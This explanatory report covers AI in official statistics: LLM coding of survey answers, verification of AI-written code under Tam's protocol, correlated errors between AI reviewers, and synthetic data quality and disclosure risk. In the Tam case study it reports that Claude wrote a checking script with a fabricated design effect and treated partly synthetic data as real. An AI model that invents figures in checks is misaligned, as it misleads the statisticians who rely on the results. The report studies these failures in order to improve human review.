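The office then tried LLMs. ChatGPT agreed with human coders about 90 percent of the time on several hundred items, roughly as often as two human coders agree. But data protection rules prevented the office from sending it the survey data, and the small models the office could run itself did much worse. The search step put the right code among the top six candidates only 54 percent of the time. When the right code was there, the best model chose it 71 percent of the time, for a combined accuracy of about 38 percent.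 A smaller, non-generative language model trained on coded receipts reached about 80 percent. *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026) reports significant improvements from larger LLMs and a search model trained for the task.

ChatGPT did only moderately well on receipt items whose text contained errors, but got 94 percent right after people corrected the text. A statistical office might therefore gain more from having staff fix badly scanned text than from having them review the codes afterwards.

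ONS plans to introduce its own receipt scanner in early 2027. ONS Data Science Campus' *ScannerAI* describes a prototype in which an LLM reads a photo of a receipt and puts the shop, items and prices in a table. Either a conventional model or ClassifAI then assigns the spending codes. Staff see the receipt next to the table, with a confidence score for the codes, and can correct the table before they approve it.

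This is dependent verification, and the reviewer has many things to check on each receipt. If each line has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-line receipt has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors. Software can catch some errors by comparing the sum of the prices with the total paid, as Statistics Norway does. This check catches misread prices but not wrong product codes, such as apple juice coded as a soft drink.

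ONS expects the scanner to save up to 7,500 hours a year. The survey collected up to 60,000 receipts in the year to March 2023, so the saving would be about seven and a half minutes per receipt. The actual saving will depend on how carefully staff check the tables, and staff would reach the expected saving most quickly by approving them without looking closely.

### The Australian census

By mid-October 2026, ABS had received close to 10.5 million household forms for its census, according to *Australians come together to complete the 2026 Census* (2026). It intended to code the occupations with its coding service. In *ABS "extensively" tests AWS-based occupation autocoder for June launch*, iTnews reports that the service classified about 95 percent of records automatically in tests before the census and left about 5 percent for clerks.

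The service runs on an older kind of machine learning, although the article describes the project as using LLM technology. APSC's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* identifies the model as a hierarchical support vector machine, which learns from coded examples and works through the levels of the classification. ABS's *Coding Service security* states that the office is exploring a language model but that the external service will use only traditional machine learning. One advantage of the older model is that staff can identify the words that led to a code. If they see that the word "prisoner" alone produced "Correctional Officer", they can look for other records with the same problem. An LLM's explanation may sound convincing without describing how the model arrived at the code.

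The 95 percent is the share of records coded, and some of those codes will be wrong. An office can code almost all records automatically if it accepts enough errors, so the coding rate is hard to interpret without the error rate.

| System | What it codes | Coded automatically | Error rate behind the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, LLM | Industry and occupation together | 52% | about 6% |
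| Statistics Norway, 2022 | Household purchases | 38% | about 10% |
| AIML4OS experiment | Occupation | 38% | 3–4% |
| AIML4OS experiment | Industry | 13% | 3–4% |
| ABS, tests before the census | Occupation | about 95% | not given |

The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. The US system requires sufficient confidence in two codes at once, and the European experiment used a stricter error limit.

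### When the benchmark is wrong

Nearly all of these results measure how often a model agrees with people, who are sometimes wrong. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and the clerks who provide the benchmark are right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and they never assign the same wrong code, they agree in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of cases. The model is more accurate than the clerks but appears to be wrong in about one case in seven. A model that copied all the clerks' mistakes would score 100 percent, even though only 90 percent of its codes were right.

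Statistics Norway requires 90 percent accuracy before it does without manual coding, because two of its coders agree about that often. This is a reasonable standard for individual codes, but the estimate of household spending could still become less accurate if the model's errors are more systematic than the coders'.

*Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) compared codes assigned by LLMs and by the survey's interviewers, called enumerators, with codes assigned by experts from the statistical office. Enumerators ask about a person's job, write a short description and choose the codes themselves. The researchers took a random sample of 1,059 records from the 2023 survey, and the experts coded the written descriptions independently of the enumerators. The researchers removed 48 records with incomplete or invalid codes and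 used 11 as examples for the LLMs, which left 1,000 for the test.

A search tool gave each LLM about 20 candidate codes. The best models matched the experts' occupation code in 62.5 percent of cases and their industry code in 65.5 percent. The enumerators matched the experts in about 51 percent of cases for occupation and 48 percent for industry. All the LLMs did significantly better than the enumerators. The cheapest, GPT-5 Nano, cost about a dollar per 1,000 records.

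The enumerators had to choose from more than 400 codes each for occupation and industry during an interview, using codebooks of 433 and 306 pages, and a spelling mistake could make the right code impossible to find. This makes it plausible that the LLMs coded more accurately. But part of the gap may come from the design of the test, because the enumerators heard the whole answer while the experts and the LLMs saw only the short written version. If a woman explained that her shop sold only meat but the enumerator wrote "retail sale of meat products", the enumerator could choose the right code and still be marked wrong because the experts chose another.

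That description, which appears in the study, could refer to a specialised food shop or to a general shop that sells mostly food, and these have different codes. Rossow and colleagues found that experts, enumerators and LLMs all coded such descriptions inconsistently. They also found cases in which the LLM's code seemed better than the experts'. In other cases the LLMs made mistakes because they assumed conditions typical of a richer country. The researchers chose the 11 examples after studying earlier errors and included explanations of the right code. These would have helped the models follow the experts' conventions, and the enumerators had no such help.

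A fairer test would record some interviews in full and have experts code the recordings. When the LLM and the enumerator disagreed, the experts could judge both codes without knowing which one came from the LLM. They would also need to check some cases where the two agreed.

Rossow and colleagues estimate that LLM coding could save enumerators 130 working days a year and headquarters staff another 43, assuming one minute per code. The International Growth Centre, which carried out the study, says in a blog post that people will still have to check the LLM's codes. If headquarters staff spend a minute checking each one, they would save none of the 43 days. The study recommends that enumerators use the time they save to write fuller descriptions, noting for example whether a shop is specialised or whether a farmer grows crops to sell. This would probably improve the codes more than having someone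 review a description such as "retail sale of meat products" a second time.

The choice of coder also affects estimates of the structure of Zambia's economy. When the researchers used GPT-5 mini to recode 7,701 workers from the 2022 survey, the share in service occupations rose from 27.7 to 32.8 percent, while manufacturing's share of employment fell from 9.4 to 7.7 percent. They conclude that Zambia may be moving towards services without first building up manufacturing, more so than previously thought. The LLM's better match with the experts gives this some support but doesn't show that the new shares are right. The model still disagrees with experts on more than a third of detailed codes, and it could be assigning too many workers to services. The office could test this by comparing the experts' and the LLM's shares in the 1,000 records both have already coded.

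## Program code and statistical methods written with AI

Once the answers have codes, a program turns the records into published figures. Ponsen and colleagues consider it less risky to have an LLM write code than to have it make calculations in production. This view is reasonable because staff can read a finished program, and it normally gives the same result when rerun on the same data. Staff still have to test the program before the office uses it.

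### Code that runs but computes the wrong thing

If an LLM misspells a command, the program usually stops with an error message. A mistake in the logic is harder to find, because the program runs normally and produces a number.

Suppose a labour force survey includes 1,000 young people, each representing 600 people in the population, and 10,000 older people, each representing 500. All are in the labour force, and 24 percent of the young people and 7 percent of the older people are unemployed. The correct unemployment rate is 8.8 percent. If one script multiplies each person's data by the survey weight and saves the result, and an LLM then writes a second script that applies the weight again, the rate becomes 9.1 percent. Young people have larger weights, so applying the weights twice gives them too much influence on the rate.

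The second script would also put the number of unemployed people at 261 million, which anyone would notice, but if it prints only the rate, a plausibility check would probably miss the error. A reviewer who reads only the second script would miss it too, because nothing in that script is wrong.

Translating a program into another language can also change its results. SAS treats a missing number as smaller than any other number, while R returns a missing value when it compares a missing number with 1. In a survey of 1,000 people, for example, 600 might have worked last week, 370 reported zero hours and 30 left the question blank. A SAS program that counts everyone with less than one hour as not working gives 400 people, or 40 percent. A word-for-word R translation may drop the 30 blanks and give 370 out of 970, or 38.1 percent. Neither program produces an error message. Someone has to decide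 which answer is right, since the original programmer may not have meant to count the blanks as not working.

### Reading, testing and comparing with the old program

Reading a program line by line can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a year typed into the code or a number with no source. It requires programming skill and gets harder as programs get longer. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *StatLLM*, had experts judge SAS code that LLMs wrote for 207 tasks at the level of a university course, most of which take fewer than ten lines. One group of experts read the code, another checked whether it ran without errors, and a third judged the output. A program that got full marks for running could therefore still score low on its results.

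*Using Large Language Models to Streamline and Enhance R&D Surveys* (Siglaugsson) describes how Statistics Iceland used ChatGPT and DeepSeek to develop 33 stored procedures, which are small programs saved in a database. They turn survey answers about research spending into a report for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. If each procedure had an independent 1 percent chance of containing a mistake that reviewers missed, the production system would have a 28 percent chance of containing at least one such mistake.

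The Icelandic design makes part of the review easier. Separate tables link each survey field to a variable in the report, so a subject specialist can check the links without reading code. The procedures also create every combination of categories in the report, including those that need a zero or a missing value. The zeros and missing values deserve a separate check, because a zero means that nobody spent anything, while a missing value means that the office doesn't know how much was spent.

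Another approach is to test the program on a few invented records and compare the result with one calculated by hand. Two people are enough to reveal that the weight is applied twice, provided their weights differ. If an unemployed person has a weight of 300 and an employed person 100, the correct unemployment rate is 75 percent, and applying the weight twice gives 90 percent. If both weights are 100, both calculations give 50 percent and the test passes despite the error. The records also have to go through both scripts, because the mistake arises only when they run together. An LLM that writes both a program and its tests can easily overlook the same problem in each, so a person should at least choose the test cases.

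Some useful checks don't require knowing the correct result. In *Transitioning from SAS to R*, Thranholm describes how a team at Statistics Denmark often checks the data for missing values, duplicate rows and unexpected changes in the number of rows after joining two registers. If a person with two jobs appears twice after a join, that person's weight counts twice in the total, and comparing the number of rows before and after the join reveals the mistake.

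An office replacing an old program can run both versions on the same data, which would reveal the double weight and the missing hours. Staff should compare individual records as well as totals, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. They should also decide beforehand which differences they will accept. Small differences are normal, since R rounds 2.5 to 2 and SAS rounds it to 3, but staff may be tempted to blame rounding for larger ones too.

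Mathematica's *Modernizing HCUP’s legacy production workflow with agentic AI* describes such a comparison for US health-care tables. The contractor used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rebuild a SAS workflow in Python from the rules behind the tables and the expected output. Staff then compared the results with those of the existing process. The contractor reports that the work took about 100 hours instead of an estimated 300. However, matching the expected tables is weaker evidence that the program is correct if the AI had access to them while writing it. Building the program with some years of data and testing it on others is safer.

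Comparing the old and new programs can't reveal mistakes that both contain. It can also miss rare cases. If a special rule applies in one month out of 50, a comparison of 12 random months has only about a one-in-five chance of including such a month.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office built its SAS-to-R translator with GPT-4, and Choi and colleagues report that the translations needed little manual correction. *Advancing SAS to R Translation with Generative AI* (Regional Statistics Conference, 2026) describes what appears to be the same tool, which now uses several LLMs. Statisticians and programmers always do the final review. The small number of corrections doesn't show how many mistakes they miss. To measure that, the office could add known errors to translated code and count how many the reviewers catch.

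Limiting how much code changes at once also helps. The Danish team tried R on real tasks for a year before switching, and it is not replacing SAS programs that work well. ONS gives its analysts version control, which lets a reviewer see exactly which lines have changed since the last approved version.

### Tam's protocol for new methods

When a statistical method is new, there is no older program to check its code against. Siu-Ming Tam, a consultant who drew up a 2014 plan for modernising the Australian Bureau of Statistics' methods, sets out a protocol for this situation in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026). It divides the work between a methodologist, an AI assistant and an auditor. The methodologist designs the method and decides how accurate it must be. The AI assistant writes code, creates test populations and runs simulations under the methodologist's direction. The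 auditor compares the results with something the assistant did not produce, such as a published figure, real survey data or a hand calculation. The office adopts nothing until the auditor has made this comparison. Tam says people skip the auditor's role most often.

Without an auditor, the same mistake can affect both the method and its test. For example, an AI assistant that applies the weights twice in a program may also apply them twice when it calculates the "true" answer, so the two results match and the error goes undetected.

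Tam distinguishes three levels of independence for the auditor:

- The weakest is a new session of the same AI that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning. It can catch careless mistakes but shares the model's systematic ones.
- A model from another provider or model family is stronger, and is the minimum the protocol requires.
- The strongest check comes from outside AI: a person who had no part in the development, real data with a known answer, or a separate implementation, for example in another programming language.

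The protocol also includes a seven-item checklist:

1. Set the target and the acceptance limit before testing.
2. Test the method on data with a known true answer, often enough that one lucky result can't decide the outcome.
3. If the method falls short, improve it and test again. Disclose any remaining problem instead of dropping the difficult tests.
4. Check the testing programs as carefully as the method itself.
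5. Test at the scale the office will use in production.
6. Prefer synthetic data or data built from published totals, and treat access to real individual records as an exception with strict conditions.
7. Keep a dated record of the tests and results, along with the code, prompts, software versions and data.

Tam calls this a minimum, and it covers only the period before production. Synthetic populations can lack the rare groups and unusual errors found in real data, so Tam also tested his method on census records.

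### What went wrong in the case study

Tam specified a method for finding the smallest sample that still gives precise estimates for the whole country and for each state, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code. Where a state's own sample is small, the method uses a model to draw on information from other states. On a synthetic population, the method cut the sample by 80 percent and met its targets in 1,000 simulated surveys.

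The method at first allowed no reduction in sample size when applied to records from the 2021 Australian census. Tam then realised that he had never compared the precision target for the states with an outside standard. The target allowed a standard error of up to 8 percent of the estimate, whereas the Australian Bureau of Statistics allows up to 25 percent for its state labour force estimates. With the new target, the sample shrank by 90 percent, from 42,018 people to 4,203.

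The first item on the checklist is meant to stop people from changing a target after a disappointing result. Tam disclosed the change and took the new target from a published standard, but much of the saving may come from the looser target. In an ordinary survey, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so raising the limit from 8 to 25 percent cuts the required sample by about 90 percent without any new method. This comparison is rough because the design also had to meet a national target, but it is a reason not to credit the method with the whole saving.

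Claude also wrote the programs that tested the method, and an early checking script used a fabricated design effect, the factor by which a survey's sampling design changes the variance of an estimate compared with simple random sampling. If the true factor is 2 and a script uses 1, the standard error is 29 percent too small, so the estimates look more precise than they are. The script also treated a partly synthetic variable as real data. Tam removed both faults before drawing any conclusions. An invented number doesn't stop a script from running, so someone has to trace each number to its source.

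Tam also tested the method's 95 percent intervals by drawing 50 samples from the census records and counting how often the intervals contained the true value. For employment in New South Wales, the largest state, the intervals contained it in only 70 percent of the samples.

Tam found that the intervals were about the right width and that the model gave its shared prediction about the same weight in New South Wales as in Western Australia. But that prediction was off by nearly two percentage points in New South Wales and by less than half a point in Western Australia, because the model applied the same pattern to every state. Tam then gave each state its own baseline level in the model, and coverage in New South Wales rose to 98 percent.

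That result came from the same 50 samples that had revealed the problem. Tam therefore drew 50 new samples and analysed them with a second implementation, written in Python instead of R. Coverage in New South Wales was now 43 out of 50, or 86 percent. Tam gives this figure a 95 percent interval of 73 to 94 percent and says the interval contains the 95 percent target, but 95 lies just outside it. If true coverage were 95 percent, a result of 43 or lower would occur about 1 percent of the time. Coverage in the Northern Territory was also 86 percent. The fix probably helped, but the intervals may still miss the true value too often in some states.

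The samples and the program changed at the same time, so either change, or chance, could have contributed to the drop from 98 to 86 percent. Running both programs on the new samples would have shown whether they gave the same results.

Claude also wrote the second implementation, which could therefore repeat a misunderstanding of the method, though not a fault in the R packages. Tam used a separate session of the same kind of assistant to review the original code, which falls short of the protocol's own minimum. He set the targets, directed the AI and judged the results himself, and he calls the auditor role "aspirational" for a single-author case study. A statistical office could give that role to a colleague who had not worked on the method. Such a colleague might have caught the error of placing 95 between 73 and 94.

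Tam reduced the amount of new code by using established packages for the main calculations, including one from Statistics Netherlands. The settings and the connections between packages still needed checking. He also reports that AI cut the time for a series of diagnostic tests from days to minutes, which makes it easier to follow up a bad result like the one in New South Wales.

### When a second AI system is a useful reviewer

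An AI reviewer is cheap enough to use on every program, but it adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In one dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although there was no publicly known link between them. Choosing a different provider, as Tam recommends, therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

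Newer studies have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

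Models may agree on an error simply because one wrong answer is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer. This could help an office avoid pairing two unusually similar models, but a mistake that nearly every model makes would still go undetected.

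These results come from questions and forecasts. Programs can go wrong in many more ways, so two models may be less likely to make the same mistake by chance. Both could still misread an ambiguous instruction, such as one that leaves out the fact that the data already include the weights.

Suppose two models each write programs for the same 1,000 tasks. They make the same mistake on 50 tasks, and each makes another 50 mistakes on tasks the other gets right. Their results therefore differ on 100 tasks and match on 900. A person who investigates the 100 differences can correct half of each model's mistakes, but 50 of the 900 matching results, or 5.6 percent, are still wrong. Differing results are a good reason to involve a person, but programs with matching results still need testing.

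The evidence on statistical analysis itself is more encouraging. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 published studies and had it write its own code to test one claim from each. For 82 of the studies, they could compare its results with reanalyses by people. The AI reached the original conclusion in 95 percent of these studies and people in 83 percent. The AI came very close to the original effect size in 40 percent and people in 28 percent, but with a wider tolerance the two were almost equal, at 65 and 66 percent.

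This doesn't show that the AI was a better reviewer. People could choose their own methods, while the AI had instructions to test the claim using the paper and the data, which may have kept it closer to the original analysis. The original result could also be wrong, in which case a good reviewer should disagree with it.

Removing the methods section from the papers hardly changed how often the AI recovered the original effect size. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the AI may have based its choice of analysis mainly on the claim and the data. An AI reviewer that works this way could judge a program's result reasonable and miss that the program departs from the office's written method.

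In nine runs, the AI reported one kind of test statistic as another, which produced an effect size of about 40,000. The researchers found these cases because they had decided in advance to inspect every effect above 10. A similar mistake that turned 0.2 into 0.4 would have passed this check. The researchers recommend using AI for a first screening, not as a substitute for experts.

AI also has limits when it grades work by people or other models. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) gave small LLMs the correct solutions to 50 statistics questions and had them mark answers. The correctness marks from one of them, a DeepSeek model, still differed from the human marks by about one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Today's larger models would probably do better.

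An AI reviewer is most useful when a person can quickly test its findings. For example, if it flags that a program applies the weights twice, it can supply a few records for which the program gives the wrong answer, and anyone can run the program on them to check. A report of no mistakes can't be checked this way, so the program still needs the same tests as it did before the review.

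## Synthetic data

Besides test populations like Tam's, statistical offices produce large files of artificial records for others to analyse. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed this in 1993 as a way to share detailed data without publishing anyone's real answers. Users usually can't compare such a file with the confidential original, so the office has to find its faults before release.

### What the files are for

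Software tests can use the least realistic data. Testing a program that reads census records requires a file with the right column names, codes and ranges, but the values can otherwise be arbitrary. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, call such placeholders dummy data. They reserve the term "synthetic data" for records generated by a model fitted to real individual records, and consider the cost of producing such records unjustified for most software tests. Dummy data are cheaper and can't reveal anything about real people.

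For teaching, the distributions should look realistic, and any relationship that students are supposed to find has to be in the file.

Researchers' needs vary more. Many offices keep detailed records in a secure environment, where staff check every result before it leaves. Raab (2026) notes in *It does what it says on the tin* that getting access can take a long time, and a synthetic copy lets researchers prepare while they wait. To write code, they only need a file with the right structure. To choose a statistical model, they need the file to preserve the relationships between variables as well. To publish conclusions from it, they need everything their analysis depends on to be right.

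Offices can also use generated values to fill gaps, for example by predicting the survey answers of people who appear only in a register. Errors matter most in this use because the values can enter published totals. Filling in individual missing answers is a long-established practice, which Turner and colleagues call imputation rather than synthesis. Some offices rule out wholly artificial records for this purpose. Yu (2025) writes in *Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment* that Statistics Canada uses synthetic data mainly for training, education and simulation, and never for official statistics.

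### How a model produces a record

Statistical models usually build a record one column at a time. A model might draw an age of 34 from the real age distribution, then draw a sex given that age, then an employment status given both. One common method uses decision trees, which sort the real records into groups of similar people and draw the next value from the matching group.

Deep generative models learn all the columns of a dataset together. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces records and another classifies records as real or generated. Training the two against each other improves both.

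An office can generate synthetic records with an LLM by turning each real row into a sentence such as "age is 34, occupation is nurse", training the LLM further on these sentences and having it write new ones. It can also ask an LLM for records without giving it any real ones. This protects the office's data, but the relationships between variables in the synthetic file come from the LLM's training text, which may describe another country or another decade.

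### Believable records in a bad file

Suppose a real file contains 1,000 people. Of the 500 who are under 40, 400 are employed, and of the 500 who are 40 or older, 100 are employed. A synthetic file has 250 people in each combination of age group and employment status. Both files have 500 people under 40 and 500 employed people, so comparing them one column at a time shows no difference. But the employment rate in the synthetic file is 50 percent in both age groups, while in the real file it is 80 percent for the younger group and 20 percent for the older group.

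The fault lies in how often each kind of record occurs, so someone who read all 1,000 synthetic records would find nothing to correct. An employed 30-year-old and an employed 55-year-old are both believable. Clerical review works for occupation codes because each code is right or wrong for a particular person, but a synthetic record does not describe a real person, so there is no right answer to check it against.

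In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) tested whether LLMs and people can recognise synthetic tables. Each table had 20 rows, taken either from one of two real datasets based on US census surveys or from one of three conventional generators trained on them. A small Llama model called 98 percent of the tables from one dataset real and every table from the other synthetic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better. On the second dataset, it recognised every synthetic table when it saw only the rows. When it also saw summary statistics, it recognised none of the tables from one generator and a quarter of those from another.

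The models' average stated confidence was between 82 and 99 percent whether they were right or wrong. In a pilot with two people and 240 judgements, the people did better than Llama, but Gemini did as well as or better than the people. These comparisons are small and unstable, with only 8 to 12 tables in each group. Newer models would probably do better. None of the synthetic tables came from an LLM, and LLM-generated records may be harder to recognise.

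How easily people can recognise a table as synthetic is also a poor test of its quality. A file with oddly rounded incomes might be easy to spot but still work well for teaching, while the file with 250 people in each group could pass as real.

### Measures that replace reading

The most direct check is to compare joint distributions in the original and synthetic data. If the original has 400 young employed people and the synthetic version has 250, a table of age by employment shows the difference. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 120 combinations of three, so software has to rank them and show staff the worst matches. In an example from *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2021), the ranking singled out body weight, and a plot showed that the synthesis had produced too many missing values. Staff can then change the model for that variable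 and try again.

Confidence-interval overlap measures how closely the results of a particular analysis match between the synthetic and original files. The office runs the analysis on both files, calculates what share of each 95 percent interval lies inside the other, and averages the two shares. Intervals from 10 to 20 and from 15 to 25 have an overlap of 0.5. Identical intervals score 1, and intervals that don't touch get a negative score.

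In the example, the overall employment rate is 50 percent in both files, with the same interval, so the overlap is 1. For the gap between the young and the old, the interval is 55 to 65 percentage points in the real file and −6 to 6 in the synthetic file, so the overlap is about −4.4. The synthetic file therefore reproduces the overall rate but is useless for studying the age gap, and the office can test only the analyses it thinks of.

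A more general measure is the propensity score mean squared error (pMSE). Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, adapted it for synthetic files. The office puts the real and synthetic records together and fits a model that estimates, from a record's values, the chance *p̂* that the record is synthetic. If *c* is the share of all records that are synthetic, then:

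pMSE = average of (*p̂* − *c*)² over all records

When the files are alike, the model can't distinguish between them, so every *p̂* is close to *c* and the pMSE is close to zero. In the example, *c* is 0.5 because each file has 1,000 records.

| Group | Real records | Synthetic records | *p̂* | (*p̂* − *c*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, employed | 400 | 250 | 0.385 | 0.013 |
| Under 40, not employed | 100 | 250 | 0.714 | 0.046 |
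| 40 or over, employed | 100 | 250 | 0.714 | 0.046 |
| 40 or over, not employed | 400 | 250 | 0.385 | 0.013 |

The average over all 2,000 records, the pMSE, is 0.0247. This number is hard to interpret by itself, so Snoke and colleagues divide it by the value expected from a correct synthesis, which differs from the original only by chance. For a model with *k* parameters and *N* records in total, the expected value is (*k* − 1)(1 − *c*)²*c* / *N*. Here it is 3 × 0.125 / 2,000, or about 0.00019, so the pMSE is about 132 times the expected value. Raab and colleagues suggest aiming for a ratio below 10.

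In simulations with ten variables and 5,000 real records, Snoke and colleagues got ratios very close to 1 when the synthesis was correct. When the synthesis ignored the correlations between variables, the ratio was about 21 if the real correlations were 0.1 and 157 if they were 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the model that estimates *p̂*. A model that includes age and employment but not their combination gives every record in the example a *p̂* of 0.5. The pMSE is then zero, which is a perfect score, even though the file has lost the relationship between age and employment. A decision tree whose settings stop it from splitting the records produces the same misleading score. Raab and colleagues found that the choice of this model matters more than the choice between the pMSE and similar measures.

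An exact copy of the real file also has a pMSE of zero, but it reveals everyone's answers, so an office can't approve a synthetic file on measures of usefulness alone.

### What a synthetic file can reveal

Yu describes three ways a file can reveal something about a real person. In identity disclosure, someone links a record to a known individual. This risk is low when every value is synthetic, because no record belongs to a real person. In attribute disclosure, someone who already knows a few facts about a person uses the file to guess another. In membership disclosure, someone works out that a person was in the real data, which can be sensitive if, for example, the data cover only people with a certain illness.

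The office can test for attribute disclosure by simulating an attack on the synthetic file. Suppose a neighbour knows a man's age, occupation and town. If four synthetic records match and three of them show a high income, the neighbour's guess that the man has a high income has an estimated 75 percent chance of being right. The office can run the same attack on the original file and compare the results.

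Part of this risk comes with the file's usefulness. If the file preserves the relationship between age and employment, anyone can guess that a person under 40 has a job and be right 80 percent of the time. In the file that has lost the relationship, the guess is no better than a coin toss. *RAPID* (2026), which treats such inferences as the main threat, notes that disclosure risk may rise as synthetic data become more useful. But this guess would be just as accurate for a person under 40 whose record was never in the data, so it is much less worrying than a guess that works only for people in the data.

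A model that generates synthetic data can memorise its training records and reproduce near-copies of them. *tidysynthesis* (2026), which presents software for producing synthetic data, warns that some methods fit the confidential data too closely. To test for this, an office can train the generator on half of the real records and hold back the rest. If the synthetic file contains near-copies of 200 of the 500 training records but only 50 of the 500 held-back ones, the generator has memorised records of real people. If the numbers were 60 and 50, the difference could easily be due to chance.

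Yu reports a suggested limit of 0.2 on the F1 score for such a test. The score here combines the share of matching records that were in the training data with the share of training records that have a match. But a file with only age group and employment status would match all 1,000 test records and exceed the limit with a score of 0.67, even though it reveals nothing about who was in the training data. Comparing the match rates for the two halves avoids this mistake.

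The test also makes little sense for a full census, which is already known to include everyone. *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) points out that methods for measuring risk generally assume the confidential data are a sample, and that researchers still disagree on how to measure risk.

Averages can hide the people and companies most at risk. If a file exposes one company out of 10,000, the average risk rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but that company may be the country's largest retailer. Yu recommends capping extreme values, rounding numbers and merging small categories before synthesizing the data. With decision trees, the office can also set a minimum group size, so that the model never draws a value from a group of one or two people.

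Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test. It adds noise so that no single record can change the result by more than a set amount. Staff still have to choose that amount, and stronger protection requires more noise, which makes the data less accurate.

Turner and colleagues rate the disclosure risk of files from deep generative models as very high, and say it is often unclear how to protect either the file or the model that generated it. An office that trains an external provider's LLM on its records also has to send those records to the provider.

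### Simulated survey respondents

An LLM can also answer a questionnaire as an imagined person, such as an unemployed 55-year-old in a small town. Gligorić suggested using simulated respondents like this to test questions.

Suppose an office describes the 1,000 people from the earlier example to an LLM, one at a time, and asks whether each is employed. If the LLM always gives the most likely answer, it outputs "yes" for all 500 people under 40 and "no" for all 500 older people. The overall employment rate is 50 percent, as in the real file, but the gap between the age groups has grown from 60 to 100 percentage points. The pMSE is about 148 times its expected value, which is worse than for the file with no gap. Comparing only overall rates would miss both the exaggerated gap in this file and the missing gap in the other.

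Sampling answers from the LLM's own probabilities restores some variety. The results are accurate only if those probabilities match the distribution of answers in the population, and the office needs a real survey to check that.

Simulating more respondents doesn't reduce systematic error in their answers. An LLM also has no information about layoffs that began last month unless someone supplies it, and a labour force survey is meant to detect such changes. Simulated respondents are better suited to checking that a questionnaire sends people to the right next question, because that test doesn't require realistic answers.

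*Necessary for What?* (2026) audits the disclosure of demographic details to LLMs that simulate respondents. Such details are a privacy problem when they come from real people, since an exact age, occupation and town may together identify someone. A statistical office that uses an outside LLM provider can avoid this problem by building its simulated respondents from published tables.

### What staff have to decide

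The main international guidance is UNECE's *Synthetic data for official statistics* (2022), an 87-page starter guide for statistical offices. UNECE (2021) reports that 50 people from 25 institutions took part in the project and that the guide includes a decision tree for choosing a method. The guide's chapter *Methods for creating synthetic data* (2023) starts with two questions for staff: what analytical value the file should keep, and how much disclosure risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk depends mainly on who will have access to the file.

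Before finishing the guide, the project invited teams to try its advice. NIST's *Data Synthesis Methods*, a list of the techniques the teams used, includes 13 teams that measured usefulness with the pMSE and ten that counted unique real records reappearing in the synthetic file. It lists only one team that simulated an attack by trying to infer a sensitive value, and one that did so by testing whether a record had been in the training data.

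An office has to decide where to set its own limits for these measures. Yu found little agreement on acceptable values for disclosure risk, and the pMSE ratio of 10 is only a rule of thumb. Staff should therefore choose limits for the intended use before they see the results, for the same reason that Tam's protocol fixes targets before testing. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, add that an evaluation has to allow for randomness in the generator. The same generator can produce a good file and then a poor one, so the office has to measure the file it releases.

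Raab's method makes several of these decisions visible. Staff choose the tables whose relationships the synthetic file should keep, and remove risky detail from them. An algorithm then adjusts a cross-tabulation of all the variables until it fits the chosen tables, and the office draws artificial records from it. The method rounds every count up to the next multiple of a limit such as 10, so that counts from 0 to 9 become 10 and those from 10 to 19 become 20. This rounding is meant to stop anyone from working out small counts by subtracting one table from another.

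Raab tried this on records for about 51,000 heads of household in Edinburgh from the 1901 census. Seven households appeared to have no family member over 15. The original forms showed that the children had stayed behind with the servants. Raab removed these households, along with three fishers, because the groups were too small to include safely.

This is unlikely to matter to someone planning a visit to the 1901 archives, but in a current file the same rule could remove a small ethnic group or a rare disability. Keeping a small group can also distort it. If three people in a group are employed and nine are not, the rounding changes both counts to 10 and raises the group's employment rate from 25 to 50 percent. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) likewise warns of bias for small groups and recommends that subject specialists review each file. They can decide whether to merge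 the group with a similar one, leave it out and say so, or give researchers access to the real records instead.

Offices can also face a trade-off between detail and timeliness. America's DataHub, a US consortium for data projects, describes choosing between one year and five pooled years of data for a synthetic version of a survey of new doctorates. One year would have shown annual changes, but with less detail. The team preferred the pooled file because annual changes are usually small and most users would want the detail for exploratory work. The team also advises separately reviewing any program code the office releases with the file, in case the code reveals confidential information.

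The last decisions are who gets the synthetic file and how to label it. Raab reports that ADR UK, a UK research-access body, recommends files that don't try to reproduce relationships between variables. Such files are fairly safe but are useful for little beyond writing code. More realistic files usually come with conditions, such as a signed user agreement.

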